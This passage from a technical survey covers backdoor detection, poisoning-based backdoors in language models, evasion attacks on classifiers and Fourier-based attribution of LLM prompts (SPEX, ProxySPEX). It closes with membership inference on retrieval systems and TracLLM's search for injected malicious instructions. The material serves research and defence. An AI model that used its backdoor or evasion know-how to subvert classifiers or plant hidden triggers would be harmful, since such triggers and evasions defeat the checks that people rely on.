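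For decision trees on uniform inputs, a defence can take no longer than running the tree once. It identifies a trigger by the depth of the leaf the trigger reaches. Suppose the clean and altered trees each have at most 1,000 leaves and differ on at most one input in a trillion. With probability at least 99%, a random trigger belongs to a leaf of the clean tree that covers at least one input in 100,000. If its leaf in the altered tree covered more than one input in ten million, the two leaves would overlap on more than one input in a trillion, and the trees would disagree on the whole overlap. The trigger's leaf in the altered tree must therefore be at depth 24 or more. In a clean tree, fewer than 0.01% of random inputs reach that depth.

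Whether a defender can reconstruct a backdoor also depends on how the attacker plants it. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers attackers who can affect training only through the labels of poisoned examples. If training on these examples installs a trigger rule, the training procedure has learned that rule from labelled data, so a defender with as many labelled examples of triggered and normal inputs can reconstruct it by running the same procedure. An attacker therefore can't use poisoned labels to install a rule that is infeasible to learn, such as a signature check. The undetectable backdoors from 2022 avoid this limit because the trainer alters the model directly or rigs the random numbers used in training.

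Kaneko tested the argument on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the secret key was a single position in the input, the attack and the defender's reconstruction improved together as the number of examples grew. When finding the key meant solving a hard cryptographic problem, both stayed at chance. The result is about reconstructing a trigger rule, not removing it, and the defender first needs examples of triggered inputs. The mitigation methods of Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues don't need such examples.

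## Evasion attacks and queries close to known inputs

Planting a backdoor requires access to the model before its release. In an *evasion attack*, the model has no backdoor, and the attacker changes a few features of an input to get a wrong answer, as when a spammer rewords a message to get it past a filter. The number of changes needed depends on how far a typical input is from one that the model gets wrong.

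### Influence and the distance to a changed answer

Total influence is the average number of an input's neighbours, the inputs one flip away, that are on the other side of the model's *decision boundary*. It does not measure how many inputs are near the boundary. A rule that copies one feature has a total influence of only 1, but every input is one flip from a changed answer. A majority vote over 101 features has a total influence of about 8, but only 16% of inputs are that close. These inputs have a 51–50 split, so any of 51 flips changes the result.

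The attacker needs more flips for the other 84% of inputs, and about 4.5 on average over all inputs. Ten well-chosen flips are enough to change the majority for 95% of inputs. Flipping each feature at random with probability 10% also makes about ten flips, but changes the majority only 20% of the time. An audit of average-case robustness would therefore miss most of the danger from a deliberate attacker.

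No balanced function resists evasion better than majority. In 1966, Harper proved that among all sets of inputs of a given size, a *Hamming ball*, which consists of all inputs within some distance of a central one, has the fewest inputs within any given number of flips. The inputs on which majority returns −1 form a ball around the all-false input, and the rest form a ball around the all-true input. For every r, any other balanced function therefore has at least as many inputs within r flips of a changed answer. With √n flips, an attacker can change the answer of any balanced classifier on about 95% of inputs when n is large.

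### Why a small error rate exposes most inputs

A model's answer can change without becoming wrong. If an applicant pays off a debt and the bank's model then approves the loan, the new answer may be correct. In *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018) therefore count an attack as successful only if the model's answer on the altered input differs from the true rule's. The inputs on which the two answers differ form the *error region*.

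The number of flips an attack needs can depend heavily on whether success is defined as changing the classifier's answer or making it wrong. Diochnos and colleagues trained a classifier on rules that output yes only when a certain set of features, out of 100, are all true. If the rule required 20 or more features, the 7,232 random training examples almost never included a yes, so the algorithm kept its initial hypothesis, which requires all 100 features. Changing this classifier's answer takes about 50 flips on average, since about half of a random input's features are false. But if the true rule requires 20 features, about ten flips satisfy it, and the classifier still outputs no, which is now wrong.

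Harper's theorem also applies to the error region. Suppose a classifier of 1,000 features is wrong on 1% of inputs. The error region is hardest to reach if it is a ball, which for this size means roughly the inputs with at most 463 true features. From there, 37 more flips cover the inputs with at most 500 true features, which is half of all inputs. Another 37 flips cover 99%. In general, expanding a region from a share μ of inputs to a share μ' takes at most about

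√n·(Φ⁻¹(μ') − Φ⁻¹(μ))/2

flips, where Φ⁻¹(μ) is the point below which a standard normal variable falls with probability μ. The table gives the number of flips that always suffices for a classifier with an error rate of 1%.

| Features | Flips to reach an error from half of all inputs | Flips to reach one from 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12 | 24 |
| 1,000 | 37 | 74 |
| 10,000 | 117 | 233 |

The number of flips grows with n, but as a share of the features it falls from 12% to about 1% for half of all inputs.

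A spread-out error region can be much easier to reach. A *Hamming code* on 63 features contains one input in 64, and every other input is exactly one flip from a member. If a classifier is wrong only on the inputs in the code, its error rate is 1.6% and an attacker can reach an error from any other input with one flip. For an error region of this size, Harper's theorem guarantees only that nine flips are enough from half of all inputs.

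The theorem shows that an error exists nearby, but not how to find it. There are about 10^15 ways to flip 12 of 100 features, and Diochnos and colleagues leave open whether efficient attacks can match their bounds. The bounds also assume uniformly distributed inputs, so they don't directly apply to images or real loan applications.

### Learning a rule that withstands evasion

A defender can try to shrink the error region by training on more data. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (Gourdeau, 2023) studies how much data this takes. The hidden function is now the true rule, and the querier is the defender, who wants a classifier with low *robust error*, the share of inputs from which an attacker can reach the error region by flipping at most ρ bits.

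If the inputs can have any distribution, random examples aren't enough even for ρ = 1. For example, if car ownership and car insurance always match, no example shows which of them the true rule uses. A classifier that uses the wrong one is still right about every real applicant, but anyone can evade it by changing one of the two features. Gourdeau proves that the same problem affects every class of rules except trivial ones, which contain only one function, or two that disagree on every input.

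The defender can do better on uniform inputs, for example when learning *conjunctions*, which are rules that output yes only if all of their conditions hold. A short conjunction outputs yes often enough for the defender to learn it exactly. A long one is hard to learn, but an attacker who can make only a few flips can rarely satisfy it. With 40 conditions, a random input satisfies 20 on average, and ten flips are enough to satisfy all 40 for only 0.1% of inputs, so a classifier that always outputs no is nearly perfect even under attack.

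This argument fails when the attacker can make 20 flips, which are enough for 56% of inputs. The defender now has to know the 40 conditions, but only one random example in 2^40 (about a trillion) is a yes. For conjunctions without negated features, Gourdeau proves that a polynomial number of examples is enough if ρ is at most of order log n, but not if ρ is larger. The positive result also holds when features are mildly dependent, meaning that flipping one feature changes an input's probability by at most a constant factor. It doesn't cover features that always match.

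### Labels of nearby inputs

Defenders often have more than random examples, because they can alter an example and ask an expert to label it, provided the result isn't too strange. In a 1992 experiment on handwriting recognition, a learning algorithm chose its own queries, and the people labelling them often found the characters meaningless. With *local membership queries*, the learner avoids this problem by requesting labels only for inputs within λ flips of a training example. Such queries make decision trees learnable on uniform inputs, so one might expect them to help against evasion too.

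Local queries don't help a defender tolerate more flips when learning conjunctions on uniform inputs. *When are Local Queries Useful for Robust Learning?* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2022) proves that 2^ρ random examples and 2^(ρ−1) local queries together aren't enough to learn conjunctions robustly against ρ flips, for any ρ from 2 to n/4. With 1,000 features and ρ = 32, or about √n, that comes to over four billion examples and two billion queries. The defender can therefore tolerate only about log n flips, the same as without queries. The result extends to weighted votes and decision lists, since both include conjunctions.

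The proof relies on nearly every answer being "no". Suppose ρ = 20 and there are two separate groups of 40 features. Each group has 2^40 conjunctions that use every feature, plain or negated, and any input satisfies exactly one of them. The true rule is a random conjunction on one of the groups, so a "no" rules out only one candidate per group. After a million examples and half a million queries, the answers have almost certainly all been "no", and the defender can't tell which group matters. A candidate from one group and a candidate from the other disagree somewhere within 20 flips of most inputs, so the classifier's robust error is at least about 25% on average.

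The lower bound holds for every radius λ, including λ = n, so letting the defender query any input wouldn't help. This changes if the conditions can't be negated. The all-true input then always satisfies the rule, and a defender can learn the rule with n queries by setting one feature at a time to false. But a random example is about n/2 flips from the all-true input, so local queries usually can't reach it. Gourdeau and colleagues leave open whether local queries help with these rules.

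### Asking for a nearby mistake

Gourdeau and colleagues then introduce a stronger query, the *local equivalence query*, in which the defender submits a complete classifier and a training example. The defender either learns that the classifier matches the true rule on every input within λ flips of the example or receives a counterexample. With λ = n, this is the ordinary equivalence query from learning theory.

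The query radius has to match the number of answers an attacker can change. Suppose that every real applicant answers no to every question, and that the hidden model follows one of two rules: it requires a yes to each of the first ten questions, or to each of the first eleven. An attacker who can change ten answers can say yes to exactly the first ten questions, where the two rules disagree. A defender whose queries change at most nine of a real applicant's answers can't tell which rule the model follows, however many queries they make.

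When λ = ρ, a simple algorithm learns conjunctions for any distribution of inputs:

1. Start with a conjunction that requires every feature to be both true and false, and so always says no.
2. Submit it with a training example. If the reply is a counterexample, delete every condition that the counterexample violates.
3. Repeat until the reply confirms the classifier around that example, then move on to the next one.

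The classifier always includes all the conditions of the true rule, so it can only err by rejecting an input that the true rule accepts. Each counterexample is such an input and lets the algorithm remove at least one unnecessary condition. Later deletions can't undo a confirmation, because they only bring the classifier closer to the true rule. With m examples, the algorithm makes at most m + 2n queries. For n = 100 and a robust error of at most 5% with 95% confidence, about 2,260 examples and 2,460 queries are enough. These numbers don't depend on ρ, whereas the lower bound for local membership queries grows exponentially with ρ.

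The table gives the bounds for several kinds of rule, ignoring constant factors. The allowed robust error is ε and the allowed chance of failure is δ.

| True rule | Random examples m | Local equivalence queries |
|---|---|---|
| Conjunction of n features or their negations | (n + log(1/δ))/ε | m + n |
| Weighted vote of n yes/no features, with integer weights whose sizes sum to at most W | (n + min(n, W)·log(W + n) + log(1/δ))/ε | m·W²·log n |
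| Weighted vote of n numerical features | (n³ + log(1/δ))/ε | no finite bound |
| The same, if inputs have length at most B and the attacker has precision τ | (n³ + log(1/δ))/ε | m·B²/τ² |

With numerical features, counterexamples can keep getting closer to the boundary. If a bank approves incomes above some secret threshold, each counterexample may only halve the range in which the threshold could lie, so the process may never end. Gourdeau and colleagues therefore limit the attacker's precision by excluding counterexamples within a distance τ of either boundary. For incomes up to $100,000 and a precision of $100, a learner can then keep its mistakes to eight or fewer. In the thesis, Gourdeau also proves that for conjunctions and ρ of at least 2, some distributions require at least on the order of n equivalence queries, so the algorithm above can't be improved much in its dependence on n.

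The main weakness of these results is that somebody has to answer the queries. If a rule is true for only one input, and that input is within ten flips of a training example with 100 features, one equivalence query finds it, but an expert labelling one input at a time might have to check 19 trillion. Gourdeau and colleagues suggest simulating the replies with an attack program that searches for errors near each training example. This resembles *adversarial training*, which adds such errors to the training data. But an attack program can miss errors, so finding none doesn't confirm that the classifier is right.

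The theory also allows for the least helpful counterexamples possible. *Learning from Equivalence Queries, Revisited* (2026) studies less adversarial counterexamples. It doesn't deal with evasion, but it cites a result by Gluch and Urbanke that could lower the estimate of how many queries are needed. If counterexamples come from a fixed, unknown distribution, the number of ordinary equivalence queries needs to grow only as a power of log(1/ε).

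Other researchers avoid queries by changing the definition of a successful attack. They compare the classifier's answer on the altered input with the true label of the original, which makes sense when small changes shouldn't affect the label, as with photographs. Random examples can then be enough to learn a robust classifier, whatever the distribution. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro showed this in 2019 for all classes with a finite *VC dimension*, the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (2026) reduces the number of examples needed to linear in this dimension. It also warns that adversarial training alone may not guarantee robustness.

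### Where Fourier analysis helps and where it fails

Gourdeau's thesis makes little use of Fourier analysis, mainly to learn majorities over an unknown subset of n features. On uniform inputs, each feature in the subset has a single-feature coefficient, equal to its influence, of at least √(2/(πn)), and every other feature has a coefficient of zero. With 101 features, about 10,500 random examples are enough to identify the whole subset with 95% confidence. The defender then has the exact rule, so there are no errors for an attacker to reach. Gourdeau uses linear algebra to learn parities exactly, and relies on counting, probability bounds and the structure of logical formulas for the results on conjunctions and decision lists.

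The guarantee for the low-degree algorithm doesn't extend to robust error. Its proof applies Parseval's identity to the average of (c(x) − g(x))², where c is the true rule and g is the approximating polynomial. For robust error, we would need to average the largest such value within ρ flips of each x, and Parseval's identity has no counterpart for a maximum. For example, if g is a yes/no function that differs from c only on the members of the Hamming code, the average squared difference is 4/64, or about 0.06, but the average of the maximum within one flip is 4, the largest value possible.

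Gourdeau asks whether an algorithm that learns a class in the ordinary sense from polynomially many uniform examples must also learn it robustly against log n flips. Without further conditions on the class, the answer is no. One counterexample uses a rule on 1,000 features that outputs yes only if each of ten separate 63-feature blocks belongs to a Hamming code. It outputs yes on about one input in 10^18, so no realistic sample distinguishes it from a rule that always outputs no. An ordinary learner can ignore the difference, but at most ten flips, one per block, turn any input into a yes. If the class contains both rules, the defender can only guess which is true, and after a wrong guess an attacker can evade the classifier from every input. As n grows, log n blocks of about n/log n features each have the same effect, and the share of yes inputs shrinks faster than any polynomial. The counterexample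 doesn't settle the question for natural classes such as weighted votes, and Gourdeau also leaves that open.

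## Masked-input queries to language models

The methods above require a fixed list of yes/no features, so they don't apply directly to language models, which take text of any length. To apply them, an outsider can fix one prompt and divide it into n parts, such as words, sentences or passages. Each part gets a bit xi, which is +1 if the part stays in the prompt and −1 if a neutral token replaces it. The outsider sends the masked prompt to the model and records a score f(x). A prompt with n parts has 2^n masked versions.

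In *SPEX*, Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025) use this set-up to find which combinations of input parts drive a model's output. For a classifier, their function f is the model's raw score for one class. For generated text, f measures how probable the model's original answer remains when parts of the prompt are missing. The Fourier expansion works as before, except that the squared coefficients now sum to the average of f² instead of 1. Computing these scores requires more access than a chat window gives. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) classes methods that need the model's probabilities as grey-box, because an outsider with strict black-box access sees only text.

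Suppose a user asks when the director of a certain film was born, and the prompt contains eight passages. Passage 2 names the director and passage 5 gives the director's date of birth. The score is 8 if the prompt keeps both passages and 0 otherwise, so

f(x) = 2 + 2·x2 + 2·x5 + 2·x2x5.

SHAP, a popular explanation method, gives each part its *Shapley value*, the average change in the score when the parts are added in random order. In terms of the coefficients, this is 2·Σ f̂(S)/|S|, summed over the sets S of odd size that contain the part. Passages 2 and 5 each get a value of 4. They would get the same values in a model with the expansion 4 + 2·x2 + 2·x5, where each passage adds four points on its own. The pair's coefficient doesn't affect the Shapley values, so SHAP can't show that the model needs both passages together.

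### Making coefficients collide

Like heavy-coefficient search, SPEX finds the large coefficients, but it does so with a *sparse Fourier transform*, which deliberately makes coefficients collide and then separates them.

In the example, the outsider chooses two signs, a and b. Passages 1, 2 and 3 copy a, passages 4 and 5 copy b, passages 6 and 7 take the product ab, and the prompt always keeps passage 8. There are four choices of a and b, so this takes four queries. Substituting into the expansion gives

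f = 2 + 2a + 2b + 2ab.

The four scores are 8, 0, 0 and 0, and the outsider can calculate the four coefficients from them. The coefficient on ab is the sum of f̂(S) over every set S whose product reduces to ab, such as {6}, {1, 4} and {2, 5}. Each of the four coefficients is the sum of a different group of 64 of the original function's 256 coefficients. *A Fast Hadamard Transform for Signals with Sub-linear Sparsity* (2013) states the general identity.

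To find which set in a group is responsible, the outsider repeats the four queries with passage 1 reversed, masking it where it was kept and keeping it where it was masked. This changes the sign of every coefficient whose set contains passage 1. The ab group stays at 2, so passage 1 isn't in its set. Reversing either passage 2 or passage 5 changes the group to −2, and reversing any other passage has no effect, so the set is {2, 5}. The same queries identify {2} in the a group, {5} in the b group and the empty set in the constant. The total is 4 × 9 = 36 queries instead of 256.

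Two large coefficients may fall into the same group. If passages 2 and 5 had both copied a, the four scores would have given 4 + 4a. Reversing passage 2 would then have reduced both groups to zero instead of leaving them at 4 or −4, which reveals the collision. SPEX randomly assigns parts to groups three times, independently. After it identifies a set in one assignment, it subtracts that set's coefficient from the groups in the other two, which may leave another large coefficient alone in its group.

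Reversing one part at a time takes n repetitions. SPEX instead reverses a group of parts each time, chosen using an error-correcting code. The pattern of sign changes then encodes the set, possibly with errors. The decoder recovers the set if its size plus the number of wrong signs is at most t. Kang and colleagues use t = 5, which lets the decoder identify a pair even if three signs are wrong. About t·log2(n) repetitions are enough, or 50 for a 500-word prompt.

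### How many queries this takes

With 2^b groups in each assignment, SPEX sends about 3·2^b·t·log2(n) queries. For a 500-word prompt with b = 8 and t = 5, the exact number is 3 × 256 × 51 = 39,168. The factor of 51 includes one repetition without reversals. Such a prompt has about 255 billion sets of exactly five words, so estimating every coefficient separately, as the low-degree algorithm does, would be far too slow.

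The number of groups has to grow with the number s of large coefficients. If 100 coefficients fall independently into 256 groups, each is alone in its group about two thirds of the time, and only about 3% collide with another in all three assignments. For sets of at most d parts, the number of queries therefore grows as s·d·log n. Amrollahi, Zandieh and colleagues proved in *Efficiently Learning Fourier Sparse Set Functions* (2019) that this order of growth is enough if the function has only s nonzero coefficients. *Learning Set Functions that are Sparse in Non-Orthogonal Fourier Bases* (2020) gives a bound with an extra factor of log(d·log n) for functions that are only approximately sparse. Kang and colleagues leave the theoretical analysis of SPEX to future work. They report that the algorithm they started from failed on every problem in their paper until they modified it.

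### How well the expansion predicts the model

Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on three tasks. DistilBERT, a small classifier, judged whether film reviews were positive. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a language model with 3 billion parameters, answered questions from the datasets HotpotQA, which requires facts from several articles, and DROP, which requires counting or arithmetic on a paragraph. The queries masked sentences in HotpotQA and words in the other two tasks.

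They used R² to compare predicted and actual scores on 10,000 new random masks per prompt. R² is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average score. The table shows some of the results with b = 8. The single-part column gives the better result from LIME and Banzhaf values, two methods that add up a separate effect for each part.

| Task | Parts in the prompt | SPEX | Best single-part method | SHAP | Coefficients SPEX kept |
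|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews | 16–31 words | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.20 | 209 |
| Reviews | 256–511 words | 0.76 | 0.62 | −6.77 | 100 |
| Reviews | 1,024–2,047 words | 0.71 | 0.59 | −17.31 | 82 |
| DROP | 128–255 words | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.14 | 59 |
| DROP | 256–511 words | 0.48 | 0.44 | −5.29 | 57 |
| HotpotQA | 16–31 sentences | 0.67 | 0.49 | 0.23 | 96 |
| HotpotQA | 64–127 sentences | 0.63 | 0.53 | −0.31 | 73 |

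SHAP is a weak baseline because Shapley values are meant to divide up the score of the intact prompt, not to predict the scores of masked ones. The single-part methods are a fairer comparison, and SPEX's lead over them ranges from large to barely noticeable. On short prompts, methods that fit every set of parts up to a given size can do better than SPEX. One that included all sets of up to three sentences reached 0.72 on the HotpotQA prompts with 16 to 31 sentences. SPEX's main advantage is that it still runs on prompts too long for those methods.

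HotpotQA also has human labels for the sentences needed to answer each question. In one prompt of 128 sentences, the strongest three-sentence interaction that SPEX found was exactly the three labelled sentences. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) objects that the labels only list the sentences, so agreement with them doesn't confirm that the model combines the sentences in the way the interaction implies. It also notes that SPEX was tested on only a few datasets.

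A case study with OpenAI's GPT-4o mini provides a more direct check. Kang and colleagues changed the trolley problem, a well-known moral dilemma, so that the trolley is heading away from the five people, leaving no reason to pull the lever. The model still answered wrongly 92% of the time. SHAP attributed the error to the two occurrences of "trolley", while SPEX found a harmful interaction between "pulling", "lever" and both occurrences of "trolley". A later summary, *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs* (Butler, Kang and colleagues, 2026), reports that replacing only "trolley" with words like "tram" made little difference, but replacing all four words with synonyms reduced the failure rate to almost zero. This supports the interaction SPEX found, though only for one prompt.

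### ProxySPEX and hierarchy

Tens of thousands of queries per prompt are too many for a large model. In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) reduced the number by using another regularity. When a set has a large coefficient, its subsets usually do too, as {2}, {5} and {2, 5} do in the film example. In 20 samples from each of two tasks, sentiment analysis and image captioning, removing one part from a set with a top coefficient left a set that also had a top coefficient more than 80% of the time.

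ProxySPEX has three main steps:

1. Query the model on uniformly random masks.
2. Fit *gradient-boosted trees* to the scores. These are a series of small decision trees, each of which corrects the remaining errors of the earlier ones.
3. Calculate the Fourier coefficients of the trees exactly and keep the largest.

About 200 coefficients were enough to match the accuracy of the full set of trees. ProxySPEX doesn't need structured masks, so it uses random ones instead of SPEX's carefully chosen queries. Butler and colleagues used between 2·n·log2(n) and 8·n·log2(n) masks. For 100 sentences, that is about 1,300 to 5,300, compared with 31,488 for SPEX with b = 8. For 500 words, it is about 9,000 to 36,000, and the upper end saves hardly any masks compared with SPEX. The tenfold reduction they claim is in the number of queries needed for equal accuracy.

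On reviews, HotpotQA, DROP and captioned images, ProxySPEX predicted scores about 15% to 25% better on average than a sparse fit using only single-part effects. The paper's main text and appendix list different Llama models for the two question-answering tasks, one with 8 billion parameters and one with 3 billion, so it is unclear which model produced the results for those tasks.

The trees can miss an interaction when none of its subsets has a large coefficient. In a simulation, Butler and colleagues built a function from ten random sets of five parts each, with no coefficients on smaller sets, and the trees did poorly. A tree normally chooses each split for its immediate benefit, and splitting on any single part gives no immediate benefit in this function.

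In *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) point out that ProxySPEX returns the coefficients of its trees rather than the model's, and the two may differ even if the outsider queries every mask. Their method, ProxySHAP, also fits trees but can use the same samples to estimate and correct the remaining error. It had lower errors than ProxySPEX across 54 datasets. The correction works best with fewer than 30 parts. With more parts or larger interactions, it can add more noise than it removes.

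### Are the spectra sparse and low-degree?

Kang and colleagues describe their expansions as extremely sparse, with as few as 10^−100 percent of the coefficients nonzero. This figure provides almost no information about the model, because a 500-word prompt has 2^500 coefficients and any list short enough to store contains a negligible share of them.

The R² values are better evidence. By Parseval's identity, R² can't exceed the share of the variance that lies on the sets in the expansion. For reviews of more than 1,000 words, an average of 82 coefficients therefore hold at least 71% of the variance, and single words alone account for at least 59%. These are surprisingly large shares for so few coefficients. It is unknown whether the rest belongs to many small coefficients, to a few that the decoder missed, or partly to errors in the estimates. SPEX found fewer coefficients in longer reviews,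 but it was also less accurate on them, so longer prompts don't necessarily have simpler spectra.

The evidence for low degree is stronger for short prompts than for long ones. SPEX can't return a set of more than five parts when t = 5, so the absence of larger sets from its results is not evidence of low degree. But on reviews of 16 to 31 words, an R² of 0.97 leaves at most 3% of the variance for larger sets, on average. On the longest DROP and HotpotQA prompts, a third or more of the variance remains unexplained.

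Other work on sparsity expands the score in ANDs and ORs of parts instead of parities. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) finds that the top 3% to 5% of these terms closely reproduce a language model's score on all 2^n masks. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) reports similar sparsity on 20 inputs. Testing all the masks is feasible only when n is small, and 3% of 2^100 terms would still be far too many to list. Sparsity in ANDs also doesn't imply sparsity in parities. A score that requires ten passages at once is a single AND but has 1,024 Fourier coefficients of equal size.

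*Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (2026) gives conditions under which most of these AND and OR terms are negligible. One condition is that the model does not rely on interactions among very many parts, which already assumes much of the conclusion. Another is that the model's average score falls steadily as more parts are masked.

Theory gives some independent reason to expect low degree. *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (2024) links transformers' difficulty with some functions to average sensitivity, which is total influence. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026) proves that a randomly initialized transformer, on long enough inputs, always has some input where no single bit flip changes the output. If training preserved this property, a transformer could not learn to copy the first bit of its input, since flipping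 that bit always changes the correct output. In the paper's experiments, however, transformers learned this function at practical lengths. Both papers study functions of the input bits, not of masks on a prompt.

### From one prompt to attacks

An expansion from SPEX or ProxySPEX describes the model's behavior on only one prompt. A different question or document defines a new function with its own coefficients, so the outsider has to start again. Running SPEX on 1,000 prompts of 500 words would take 39 million queries, and the resulting expansions could predict scores only for masked versions of those prompts.

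Even for the one prompt, the accuracy figures come from text with about half its words masked. A uniformly random mask of 1,000 words keeps between 469 and 531 of them 95% of the time, so the tests almost never include anything close to the prompt the user wants explained. Kang and colleagues partly address this by starting from the intact prompt and masking the parts each method ranks as most important. On long prompts, masking the parts ranked highest by SPEX changed the score more than masking those ranked highest by the single-part methods.

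Both methods are meant for explanation, and as of December 2026 no published attack seems to use Fourier analysis of masked prompts to copy a language model or infer private data. *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (2025) describes extraction attacks that instead collect a model's answers to many different prompts, which suits an attacker who wants a copy that works on new prompts.

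*Mask-based Membership Inference Attacks for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2024) describes the closest privacy attack, which targets systems that look up documents before they answer. The attacker masks hard-to-guess words in a document and asks the system to fill them in, without needing to compute any coefficients. If the system gets most of the words right, the document is probably in its database.

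Defenders also use similar queries. *TracLLM* (2025) divides long documents into 100-word passages to find the ones that contain malicious instructions. One of its simple baselines removes one passage at a time and measures how much less likely the model's output becomes. If two passages carry the same instruction and either is enough to produce the output, removing one may change nothing. An expansion over random masks could reveal both passages, because some masks remove them together.

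Shapley values, like other explanations, can leak private inputs. *SoK* describes an attack by Luo and colleagues on commercial services for tabular data. The attacker learns how inputs relate to Shapley values by querying the service, then reconstructs another user's features from that user's explanation report. As in the Boolean inversion game, more important features were easier to recover, and the target didn't have to be in the training data. A full Fourier expansion determines the Shapley values, so publishing the expansion would reveal at least as much.
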